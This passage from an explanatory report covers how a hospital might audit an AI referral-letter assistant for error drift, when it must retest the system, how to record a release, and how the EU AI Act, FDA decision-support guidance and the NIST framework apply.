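where C(200, j) is the number of ways to choose j letters from 200. For 27 errors this gives 6.7%, and for 28 it gives 4.3%. The lowest alarm count with a false-alarm rate under 5% is therefore 28.

| Alarm at | False alarms per audit | At least one false alarm in 12 audits | Detects a true rate of 15% | Detects a true rate of 20% |
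|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 errors | 4.3% | 41% | 68% | 99% |
| 31 errors | 1.0% | 11% | 45% | 96% |

A 41% chance of a needless shutdown each year is too high, but an alarm at 31 errors would miss more than half of rises to a 15% error rate. A compromise is to switch to the fallback at once if there are 31 or more errors, and to audit another 200 letters if there are 28 to 30, switching if the second sample also has at least 28. This rule causes a false shutdown in about 1.1% of months. If the error rate rises to 15%, the rule detects it in the first month 61% of the time and within three months 94% of the time.

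An alarm is evidence that the error rate exceeds 10%, but not necessarily of drift. The release test had an upper bound of 12.8%, and if that was the true rate all along, about a third of audits would reach 28 errors without any drift. The calculation also assumes that letters are independent, so a batch from one careless practice will cause extra false alarms. Under the hospital's original 5% limit, the same method gives an expected count of ten errors and an alarm threshold of 16, with a false-alarm rate of 4.4%.

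### Changes that require a full retest

A full retest means refitting the correction, checking the threshold again and running the final test on letters that nobody has used for tuning. These changes require one:

- a new model or model version, even if the provider describes it as an improvement;
- an edit to the prompt, the output format or the model's effort setting;
- a new retrieval component, verifier or lookup tool;
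- a guideline that changes which mark is right, after clinicians have relabelled the affected letters;
- a new clinic, patient group or letter template;
- a new way of using the scores, such as drafting several marks and keeping the most confident.

Newer releases should be tested like any other model. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested three successive Llama models on 14 pairs of survey measures, and the newest did worst. The sample is tiny, but it is enough reason not to assume that a newer model is better.

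Smaller changes need less retesting. If the cost of a review rises, engineers can recalculate the cut-off from existing scores, then check the error bound for the newly accepted letters. If someone corrects a spelling in a guideline, engineers only need to rerun the system on the fixed set of test letters.

### The release record

The hospital should write down exactly what its test supports, so that someone can later tell whether the claim still applies. Xia and colleagues argue that when an uncertainty signal serves as evidence for a release or a rollback, its scope, traceability and coverage matter more than numerical calibration alone. Suppose a fresh test of 1,000 letters repeated the earlier result, with the cut-off fixed in advance. The record might read:

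| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System tested | Exact model version, prompt, effort setting, temperature of 1.34, cut-off of 0.84, pipeline checks and guideline register |
| Cases | 1,000 letters drawn at random, with dates, clinics, patient groups and exclusions |
| Labels | Two clinicians working independently, with a panel for disagreements |
| Result | 400 marks accepted, 40 wrong |
| Bound | True error rate at most 12.8%, with 95% confidence |
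| Not established | The 1% limit on urgent patients marked "routine", because only about 50 letters were urgent |
| Conditions | Same clinics and templates, current guidelines, working blood-result lookup |
| Ends when | A listed change occurs, an audit fails or 12 months pass |
| Responsible person | Name, and authority to start the fallback |

A supplier will most want to leave out the "not established" row, but without it a reader could take the 12.8% bound to cover the most dangerous errors too.

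### Legal duties and official advice

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed its main duties for high-risk systems in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A referral assistant could fall into the second group, depending on its intended purpose and its classification under medical-device law, which applies separately.

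Articles 13 to 15 contain the duties closest to this subject. Article 13 requires instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits and override it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life and a statement of the accuracy measures used. None of them prescribes a calibration measure, an error limit or a display of confidence, and the Omnibus did not change their wording. These duties fall mainly on the provider, which may be the hospital if it builds the assistant itself.

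By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply in full. Its guidance on the monitoring plans that providers of high-risk systems must include in their technical documentation is due by 2 September 2027. Systems already on the market before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a hospital should ask whether a new model version counts as such a change. Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and teaching clinicians what "69%" means would be a sensible part of that.

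In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's nonbinding interpretation of this exclusion. To qualify for the exclusion, software must, among other things, let a health professional independently review the basis of each recommendation. The referral assistant's accepted marks would probably fail this condition, because no clinician reviews them before they take effect. The FDA considers that software for time-critical decisions also fails it, partly because people under time pressure rely too heavily on automated suggestions.

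For software that developers want excluded from the definition of a device, FDA guidance recommends that they plainly describe the data and validation results, including any patient groups for which performance is untested or highly variable, and warn about missing or corrupted inputs. The guidance doesn't name a calibration measure. Software that counts as a device faces other requirements, which this guidance doesn't cover.

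NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is also advice, which the OECD's entry on the *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes as voluntary and non-binding. The framework encourages organizations to monitor systems in use and document the limits of their tests, but it doesn't prescribe a calibration measure. NIST is revising it, partly because the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

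| Text | Binding? | Position in December 2026 | Calibration measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | None prescribed |
| FDA guidance on decision support | No, but the statute it interprets is | Final | None prescribed |
| NIST framework | No | Version 1.0, under revision | None prescribed |

A hospital that wants calibrated scores has to write its own limits into the purchase contract, along with the right to be told of every model change and to repeat the tests.
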